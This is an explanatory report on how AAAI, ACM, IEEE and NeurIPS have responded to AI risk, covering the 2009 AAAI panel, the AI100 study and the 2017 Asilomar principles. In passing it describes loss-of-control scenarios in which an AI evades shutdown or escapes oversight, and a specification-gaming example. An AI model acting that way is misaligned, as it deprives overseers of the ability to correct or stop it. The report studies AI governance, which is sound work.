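# How AI Conferences and Professional Societies Have Responded to AI Risk

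## What can a conference or professional society do about AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers govern part of their own work through professional societies, which are membership bodies for a discipline, and conferences, where reviewers select much of the field's research for publication. Since 2008, societies and conferences have set up expert panels on the dangers of AI, written principles and codes of ethics, told authors to discuss how their research affects society, and sent worrying papers to special reviewers. They mostly influence individual researchers, who want to publish and keep their standing among colleagues. They are not regulators, and a company can build a very powerful AI system without their permission.

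### Near-term harms and catastrophic risk

"AI risk" covers two different worries. Near-term harms come from systems in use or close to use, and include discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and unsafe products. For example, a model that decides on a bank's loans might turn down applicants of one race more often than equally creditworthy applicants of another.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction and permanent loss of control over AI systems. People lose control of a system when they can no longer correct, stop or direct it. The standard example is a system that spreads beyond its developers' reach and defeats every attempt to shut it down.

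Some dangers belong under both headings. A criminal who uses AI to break into one hospital's computers does near-term harm, but an attacker who used the same skills to bring down power and water systems across many countries at once could cause a catastrophe. The labels are a little awkward because "near-term" describes when a harm arrives and "catastrophic" describes how large it is, so a catastrophe could also be near-term.

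### The bodies and who runs them

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is the scientific society for AI. It lists conferences, a quarterly magazine, grants and outreach to governments among its activities. Under its bylaws, people join by applying and paying dues. Regular members elect twelve councilors to the Executive Council, four each year for three-year terms. Student members cannot vote.

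The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing as a whole. It has more than 100,000 members, over half of them outside the United States. Its highest authority is a 16-member Council, according to ACM's *About Governance*, and beneath the Council 37 special interest groups elect their own officers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is larger, and reports over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. Its members are engineers and scientists of many kinds, and AI is one of dozens of interests. IEEE divides its work among major boards, including ones for publications and education, which report to a Board of Directors.

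A non-profit foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which began in 1987 and is one of the largest meetings in machine learning. Eight of the fifteen board members listed in *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) work for companies, including Google DeepMind, Apple, Microsoft and Meta. The rest come from universities and research institutes. For the 2026 meeting, the board appointed a senior program chair, who then built a team of program chairs in discussion with the board (NeurIPS, 2026). Program chairs are volunteer researchers who run the conference's paper selection for one year and set its submission rules. Because a new team takes over each year, an ethics rule can lose its supporters soon after they introduce it.

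### Why conference papers carry weight

Machine learning researchers mostly publish their finished work at conferences, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Reviewers at the main machine learning conferences judge full papers, and researchers list accepted papers on their CVs when they apply for jobs and grants.

Competition for places at NeurIPS is heavy. The conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, about one in four (NeurIPS, 2025). About 26,000 people registered that year, compared with 1,354 who attended in 2010.

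A dispute in March 2026 showed both the value of these papers and the limits of a conference's authority. NeurIPS released a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explained that the handbook linked to a government search tool covering more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, as did the China Association for Science and Technology, which The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US* described as the country's largest federation for the relevant professions. The association said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), would leave NeurIPS papers out of its evaluations, which implies that they had counted before.

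NeurIPS apologised within four days, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and narrowed the rule. But the dispute had lasting effects. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had already announced that she would not review for the conference that year. A conference needs authors and unpaid reviewers at least as much as they need it, and it must obey the law of the country where it is incorporated. These constraints also apply to any rules it makes about AI risk.

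### Accepting, rejecting and attaching conditions

A conference's bluntest option is to refuse a paper. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), reviewers may flag a submission that seems to violate the conference's Code of Ethics, and an ethics committee then comments on it. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science. NeurIPS also refuses any research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a violation comes to light later, the conference can revoke the paper's publication and inform the authors' employers.

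Two things limit how much harm a conference can prevent by rejecting a paper. First, authors may post the paper online before or during review. Rejection then denies them a credential but leaves the result in circulation, and most of the harm a dangerous result could do does not depend on a conference accepting it. Second, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the research is already done by the time a paper is submitted. Rejection can therefore only discourage later projects of the same kind.

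A conference can accept a paper with conditions. In 2020 NeurIPS accepted seven papers only on condition that their authors revised their discussion of broader impacts or removed problematic datasets. SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks, attached a different kind of condition in 2015. Researchers had measured internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. After long debate, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top that flagged the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take the case as a sign that the committee was paying attention, but also as a warning that reviewers have little to enforce when their research community has not agreed on its norms. People disagree more deeply about catastrophic risk than about consent, so the warning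 applies more strongly to catastrophic risk.

### Codes, standards, panels and advice

A professional society can hold its members to a code of ethics. At ACM, a person who suspects a violation can file a complaint, normally within 180 days, and the chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether to take it up. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and can include bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM. A member who contests a sanction can have a hearing before the ACM Council, and the sanction stands only if three-quarters of all Council members vote against the member. AAAI's Executive Council can expel a member for cause by a two-thirds vote.

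ACM has used these powers. Its magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, carried a notice of a case in which repeated ethical violations led to a revoked membership and a ban. But people can write software or train a model without belonging to ACM, so expulsion does not end a career the way losing a licence ends a doctor's. ACM also keeps its disciplinary proceedings largely confidential, which makes them less useful as a warning to others. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, some people have argued that the society should disclose more about the violations it finds.

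IEEE's particular strength is technical standards, which are agreed specifications for how to design, test or run something. An older IEEE fact page, *At a Glance*, listed 1,144 active standards and over a thousand more projects in development. Such standards are a form of soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* uses law professor Gary Marchant's definition of soft law as measures that set real expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. A company can ignore a standard it finds inconvenient until a buyer writes it into a contract, an insurer makes it a condition of cover, or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

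Societies can also convene experts. AAAI's Executive Council can appoint any committees it thinks necessary, and the society has used presidential panels to study the future of AI. A panel costs little and can study a question long before any product or law exists, so panels suit speculative dangers better than paper review does. However, nobody is required to follow a panel's report, and its conclusions depend heavily on who chose the panelists.

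Finally, a society can advise governments, which matters because governments, unlike societies, can compel companies to act. ACM has a Technology Policy Council, with committees for the United States and Europe that ACM says offer technical expertise to policymakers. US tax law limits how far a charity can take such work. AAAI's bylaws, which follow the rules for tax-exempt charities, bar it from making lobbying on legislation a substantial part of its activities and from taking any part in election campaigns.

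### Work that nobody submits

If a company trains a model, keeps the details secret and sells access to it without submitting a paper, a conference has no paper to reject or author to question. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics applies to research "submitted to NeurIPS", and a conference could hardly claim wider authority, since it has no right to inspect laboratories.

ACM's code applies to all of its members' professional work, including secret work for an employer, but it does not bind the employer itself. Somebody who knows about the conduct would have to report it, probably at some risk to their own job, and ACM could not force the company to hand over documents. Its officers may also decline a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest, and an employer might well qualify. An IEEE standard could cover unpublished work if the company chose to apply it. All these bodies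 therefore have the least leverage when a developer stops publishing, which it might do precisely because a system is valuable or dangerous.

### Institutional review boards

Medicine and psychology have an older check, the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Researchers describe the project to the board, assess the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them. Many critics complain that the system is bureaucratic and that boards decide similar cases differently, but surveys suggest that researchers generally see it as useful and necessary.

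IRBs seldom cover machine learning research because most of it, such as work on training models faster, has no human subjects in the usual sense. Prunkl and colleagues note that even when a board does examine a project, it pays much less attention to what others might later do with the results than to direct effects on the participants. A model that could help someone plan an attack years later may pose no risk to the volunteers who tested it. IRBs have historically been rare in computer science, and they are becoming more common there mainly through research that involves people or their data. NeurIPS requires authors who work with human participants to follow their institution's process, or to arrange an informal equivalent if there is none. The conference also gets IRB approval for its randomised experiments on its own review process, because reviewers and authors are the subjects.

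Funders, like IRBs, can step in early, and some ask about wider effects on society, but asking early does not guarantee good answers. When a British research council asked nanoscience applicants for a register of risks, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Some applicants said afterwards that they had felt unqualified for the task.

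### The recombinant DNA precedent

Scientists have stopped their own research over a possible danger at least once, and people who worry about AI have often cited the case. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces its history. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University proposed to insert genetic material from SV40, a monkey virus, into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Such combinations of genetic material from different organisms became known as recombinant DNA. Other scientists worried about the biological hazards, and in January 1973 Berg organised a first meeting on laboratory safety at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California.

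That June, scientists at another conference wrote to the US national academies to ask for guidelines. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg, which published an open letter in 1974 calling for a moratorium until researchers understood the hazards better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and journalists to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, turned those recommendations into guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded.

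Berg later credited the success to a narrow agenda, limited to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Critics object to this narrowness because a small group of specialists decided which questions counted, and the public heard the answers afterwards. About 25 years later, many of the original organisers joined ethicists, lawyers and officials for a follow-up meeting. Those present agreed that the model was no longer suitable, partly because commercial money had given scientists conflicts of interest.

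The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is an attractive but imperfect precedent for AI. The biologists paused before most of the experiments had happened, and a public funder then made its grants conditional on following the rules. An AI conference reviews finished work and has no research funding to withhold, and the companies that build the largest systems do not depend on a funder like the NIH. The precedent still appealed to AI researchers. An AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009, and the organisers of a 2017 meeting on AI principles chose the same place.

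### Episodes from 2008 to 2025

- **2008–09:** An AAAI presidential panel studies long-term AI futures, including loss of control.
- **2016–19:** IEEE writes guidelines on ethical design. An early draft includes a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).
- **2017:** Researchers and entrepreneurs draw up a list of AI principles at Asilomar.
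- **2018:** ACM adopts a revised code of ethics. AAAI and ACM hold their first joint conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.
- **2020:** NeurIPS requires authors to write about the broader impact of their work.
- **2021 onwards:** NeurIPS issues ethics guidelines for authors and reviewers, and later a Code of Ethics.
- **2023 onwards:** Public statements on extinction and superintelligence confront the professional societies with the question of catastrophic risk.
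- **2025:** An AAAI presidential panel reports on the future of AI research, with a survey of researchers.

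## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–09 conclude about loss of control?

The panel thought people were unlikely to lose control of AI systems on a large scale, and suggested that researchers tell the public so. It also called for more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. Its co-chairs published these findings in August 2009, in a short interim report with little argument for them. No final report seems to have followed.

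### The panel and its task

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study in 2008 as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said AAAI would have had to make some sort of statement eventually because so many people had become worried about the rise of intelligent machines.

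Much of the worry came from two ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that smart machines would design even smarter ones, in an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the "Singularity", the moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. The technologist Raymond Kurzweil looked forward to this, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found it unnerving. Horvitz thought there was something religious about the appeal of such ideas and compared them to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry believers up to heaven.

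AAAI lists 25 panelists, including the co-chairs. Nearly all were computer scientists, among them Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Andrew Ng. The panel did not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Joy, the people best known for the warnings it assessed.

AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about loss of control, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies that constrain autonomous systems would be worthwhile.

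The panelists split into three subgroups and talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them then met in private on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. In July some of them presented highlights at a large AI conference in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) had announced the one-hour session. The interim report came out in August.

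### What the subgroups reported

The subgroup on pace, concerns and control dealt with the catastrophic scenarios. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the more ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI.

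The subgroup therefore suggested that AI researchers tell people the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

However, panelists agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do would be valuable. To verify a system is to check, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behaviour stays within set limits. For example, an engineer might prove that a robot arm can never exceed a certain speed, whatever signals its sensors send. Some panelists also wanted researchers to better define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different kinds, so that they could work out how likely and how dangerous each was.

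Although the panel as a whole doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, the chair of this subgroup expected something very similar. He was David McAllester, who led the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. In a blog post, *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) recounted a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they now can. Later, a computer would make a better version of itself, and the process would repeat. He called this the "AI chain reaction", and it closely resembles Good's intelligence explosion. Nothing in Fortnow's account suggests that McAllester expected people to lose control as a result. Fortnow, a computer scientist, disagreed with McAllester's forecast and thought that human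 reasoning and self-awareness would always be beyond machines.

Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired a subgroup that AAAI listed as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". By August, Horvitz and Selman were describing its subject as "shorter-term challenges", and their report contains no estimate of when any advance might come. The subgroup recommended work on privacy, on smoother handovers between automated systems and people, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty.

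The panel also discussed the use of AI by criminals and hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which anyone had used AI maliciously, but they could easily imagine a computer virus that learned about its victims over a long period and then secretly acted against them. The panelists wanted research on defences to begin before any evidence of such crimes appeared. This was good advice, and more cautious than their advice on loss of control, where they also lacked evidence but wanted to reassure the public. The difference is partly reasonable, since computer viruses already existed and making them smarter required only a small advance.

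The last subgroup, led by David Waltz of Columbia University, considered ethical and legal issues. Its members asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, especially if the system made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. They also worried about machines that seem to care for people but feel nothing, and they wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join the research.

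### What the panel left unargued

Horvitz and Selman recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not state that rationale. Readers have to infer it from remarks made for other purposes.

The nearest thing to evidence is their comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting. The biologists met during a moratorium and urgently needed to decide what to do, while AI had no such emergency. Horvitz and Selman described AI's progress as "relatively graceful" and noted that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the co-chairs cited the book and forthcoming film *The Singularity Is Near* as an example.

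Slow progress was a decent reason to think that no catastrophe was imminent in 2009, but a much weaker reason to rule out a later one. An intelligence explosion is a sudden speeding up, so decades of steady progress beforehand are little evidence about whether one will occur. To rule it out, the panel would have needed an argument about the process itself, such as that each improvement to an AI system makes the next one harder to find, so that a chain of improvements soon slows almost to a stop. The interim report has no such argument. It also gives no separate reason for doubting loss of control, which could happen without an explosion if people gradually handed important decisions to systems they could not correct.

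The co-chairs also did not specify what probability or period they meant by "low likelihood". Many people would call a 1% chance of catastrophe over the following century low, and many would also think it justified a serious research programme, given how much was at stake.

If panelists were unsure what "intelligence explosion" meant and wanted technical work to find out how likely one was, they should have waited for that work before they recommended telling the public that one was unlikely. They could still reasonably doubt a vague claim while wanting someone to make it more precise.

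Horvitz and Selman also emphasized that the fears came from novels, films and futurists. That may explain why the public was frightened, but it isn't evidence about whether the fears were correct. Good was a mathematician, and the strength of his argument depends on its premises.

The document was only an interim summary, and the panel may have meant to give its reasons later. The proposal for research on verification was also useful whether or not the panel was right about the odds.

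### Reception, and the missing final report

The press emphasised the catastrophic scenarios more than the panel did. The New York Times put the worry about machines outsmarting people in its headline, although the article reported that the researchers had generally discounted centralised superintelligences. They were more concerned about lost jobs, criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and robots that kill autonomously, which they agreed existed already or soon would. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. Two days after the Times article, *New Scientist* published "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the coverage.

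Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting on long-term futures had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic and had thought that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. Afterwards he wanted to be more outspoken, particularly about a near-term harm, the vast amount of data that others collect about people's personal lives.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to engage the public early, before opposition hardened as it had over genetically modified food. AAAI's panel planned to engage the public, but mainly to explain why people need not worry. This did not satisfy people who took the danger seriously. One online critic who came across the interim report complained that they could find nothing AAAI had published to justify its position.

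A fuller justification might have appeared in the final report, which The New York Times expected by the end of 2009. In August of that year, Horvitz and Selman wrote that it "has not yet been issued". AAAI's web page about the panel links to the co-chairs' report and the slides from the July briefing but lists no final report, so probably none ever came out. If so, AAAI never published the panel's answers to several of the questions in its brief, including when major advances might arrive and whether research needed guidelines. Horvitz had told The New York Times that scientists might do some research in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report does not discuss this idea.

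### How opinion changed

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2008–09 that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panelists had found them too alarmist. By the time of the slides, Selman thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

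Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that other systems would interpret sights and sounds, but none did so reliably. Then neural networks, programs that learn from examples, began to recognise images and speech. Their core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed far more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had moved away from neural networks before it came.

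Slow progress was the best reason the panel gave for its lack of urgency, and within about five years that reason no longer held. Selman's account shows that leading AI researchers were poor judges of how fast their own field would move, and the panel had asked the public to trust that kind of judgment. The account does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

Selman still saw no consensus on what to do. In 1975 the biologists could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one. This preference was in line with the panel's proposal for verification research, which had held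 up better than its reassurances.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz decided that the panel's questions were too large for one study. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a programme that would revisit them every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee with rotating members, which recruits a new panel for each report, and an archive at Stanford, kept so that later panels can see what earlier ones got wrong.

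Loss of control was one of eighteen topics Horvitz proposed. He asked whether superintelligent systems could escape human control, by what paths, and what research might make that less likely. This was more open than the interim report, which had treated the possibility as unlikely from the start. But Horvitz still expected delays in deploying useful AI, in hospitals for example, to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also worried that premature fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research.

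The study has produced reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026. For the 2021 report, a panel of 17 answered 14 questions from the standing committee, according to UT Austin's *AI becomes ubiquitous, there are risks, says new AI100 report*. The panel included Craig Boutilier, who had been at Asilomar in 2009. Stanford HAI's announcement, *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence*, used near-term harms as its examples of danger, naming algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI for deliberate deception.

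The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12, and Sheila McIlraith, another participant in the 2009 meeting, chairs the standing committee. Smith (2026) lists the report's twelve main points in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman had cited science fiction as a reason the public worried too much. Another point is that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk, much as Tambe's subgroup had feared.

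Wooldridge also reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions in a talk at Stanford that month. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he asked, among other things, why the field's insiders had underestimated how far AI would advance as developers used more computing power and data. The 2026 panel was more careful about its own foresight and warned readers that its report would be out of date by the time they read it (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

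## How were the 2017 Asilomar principles agreed, and how were they received?

Attendees at a private conference chose the principles by survey, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, hosted the conference, and no professional society ran the process. Thousands of people later signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them. Some critics thought the principles exaggerated the danger from superintelligence, while others thought they did far too little about it.

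The 2017 conference had ties to the professional societies. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, helped organise it, as well as the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico that led to it.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Puerto Rico meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers barred journalists and prohibited sharing another person's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped fund the meeting. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, joined a panel on law and ethics.

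The guest list was broader than the AAAI panel's. Vernor Vinge, whose warnings the AAAI panel had assessed in his absence, took part in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned for years about uncontrolled superintelligence, also took part. Selman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave talks in the same session.

Participants also contributed to a document on research priorities, which became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the document. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called it a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's work. Their short-term priorities included unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They also wanted technical work on making systems do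 what people intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again, which would follow the instruction but be useless.

The long-term priorities concerned AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. One problem was how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times. Results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel imply that a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove the reliability of another system that reasons as it does. An AI system that designed its own successor would run into this obstacle.

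Russell and colleagues argued for this research by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy because the chance of fire is low but not negligible. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The Rutherford story is weak evidence about AI, since plenty of technologies that experts dismissed never arrived. But the insurance argument is sound, and it counts against the AAAI panel's reassurances. It justifies only a modest investment, though. Restricting AI research would require a stronger argument.

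Musk backed the priorities with $10 million, which paid for 37 projects, according to *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018).

### The meeting at Asilomar

In January 2017 the winners of those grants presented their work at a workshop at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. A two-and-a-half-day conference followed. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 people, one of them unidentified. They included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. AAAI and IEEE each had someone on a panel on the last morning.

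Superintelligence took up one afternoon, and other sessions covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought this mixture was deliberate. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he joked that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment and had only listened to Musk on superintelligence because they happened to be in the area. One popular talk was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

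Alexander thought the conference made everyone believe that everyone else valued this research, whether or not they did. His remark is more telling because he was sympathetic to the cause. It also gives reason for caution about the survey results, since people who have just seen others applaud an idea may be less willing to vote against it.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The organisers began drafting the principles before the Asilomar conference. They read earlier reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps that could become principles. They then surveyed the people who planned to attend and heavily revised the list using their suggested improvements and additions.

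At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, wrote several new principles, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the 90% threshold for adoption but no results for individual principles, so readers can't tell which ones barely passed.

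Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led Alexander's table through the arguments, but Alexander heard that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

### What a 90% threshold selects for

If all 157 people voted, 16 objectors could block any principle. The easiest way to satisfy nearly everyone is to leave out whatever they disagree about. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and what anyone should give up to prevent it.

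People who disagree widely about the risks of AI can all sign Principle 21 without changing their plans. It requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" for those risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one signatory puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths, which would justify an enormous effort. Another signatory puts the chance at one in a hundred million, which gives 80 expected deaths and would justify very little effort.

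Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, also pointed out in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the damage or the two combined, and that a large enough disaster dominates the calculation however unlikely it is. The size of a disaster depends partly on whom one counts. If the second signatory also counted a hundred trillion people who might live in the future, the expected deaths would rise from 80 to a million, with no change in the odds.

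The principle still had substance despite the threshold. Nobody who thought catastrophic risk from AI was too far-fetched to plan for could honestly support it, and several attendees had been publicly sceptical about superintelligence. The vote is therefore decent evidence that the subject had become respectable, at least among the people the institute chose to invite.

### What the principles ask for

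The principles fall into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, on research, call for beneficial goals, funding for safety, contact with policymakers, a cooperative culture and no cutting corners to win a race. Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, mostly address near-term harms. They cover safety, explanations when a system causes harm or influences a court decision, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. They also include value alignment, which means designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values.

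The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its last five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Principle 19, on capability caution, notes the lack of consensus and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. A signatory would have to stop claiming that machines could never match people, but need not believe that they soon will. Principle 20 states that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves proportionate care and resources. A laboratory director who followed this would presumably spend more on safety as systems improved, but the principle does not specify how much.

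Principle 22, the most demanding, requires developers to place "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. This covers the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted. A signatory who built such a system would need to test and contain it, and perhaps withhold it. But the principle applies only to systems "designed" to do this, so a company could sell a model as a coding assistant, use it to help build its successor, and argue that it never designed the model to improve itself.

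Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only if it served ethical ideals that most people share and benefited everyone, not just one country or organisation. Taken literally, this would stop a company from building superintelligence mainly for its shareholders, or a government from building it to defeat a rival. Lin thought it might be the most ambitious of all the principles, and asked whose ethics should count if people don't share the same ethics. The principle also leaves open who would judge whether a project qualified.

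Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must", and two of those are on catastrophic risk and self-improvement. The word is a little misleading in those two, because they call for "commensurate" mitigation and "strict" safety measures, and each signatory can decide how much that requires.

### Too alarmist or too weak?

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked what he thought principle 19 implied. He agreed with its wording because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to suggest superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a concern he called a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. He worried more about job losses, and about a terrorist who might program an AI system to kill all Americans.

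Weld read urgency into a sentence that gives no dates. His terrorist is also a catastrophic risk by any normal standard, so his real disagreement was about loss of control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He thought AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible. If they were wrong, they would still be well prepared. That argument works only if preparing takes little away from other work, and Weld complained that it would take attention from other problems.

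Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, refused to sign the principles. Their transparency provisions apply when a system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision, which Hibbard (2017) called much too narrow in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. He wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced system was for and how it worked, because such systems could manipulate people too subtly for them to notice. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles in good faith. He answered the objection that openness would help criminals by saying that data mattered more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of computers and electricity. He added that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a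 stronger principle if the institute had invited them to Asilomar.

He may have been right about detection, since large data centres are hard to hide. But publishing the methods of a dangerous system could still shorten the work for anyone who already had the computers and data.

Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, criticized the principles more harshly. They thought AI could threaten humanity as nuclear weapons do, and judged the principles far too weak for such a danger. They started from the precautionary principle, which holds that society should act against a possible grave harm before anyone can prove it will happen. If nobody knows whether or when a dangerous AI system will arrive, they argued, states should agree in advance on red lines and enforce them. Principle 19 is based on the same uncertainty but only advises people to avoid strong assumptions.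 They also objected that principle 20 does not address whether anyone may impose profound changes on life at all.

Their most practical criticism concerned principles 4 and 5, on trust and cooperation between developers. A researcher whose employer wants secrecy, for profit or national security, might have to risk a job or even prison to comply. This is a serious problem for any voluntary code, and members of ACM and IEEE face it too. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, published a milder critique in 2018. It welcomed the attention from prominent people but criticized the principles' basic design and their details.

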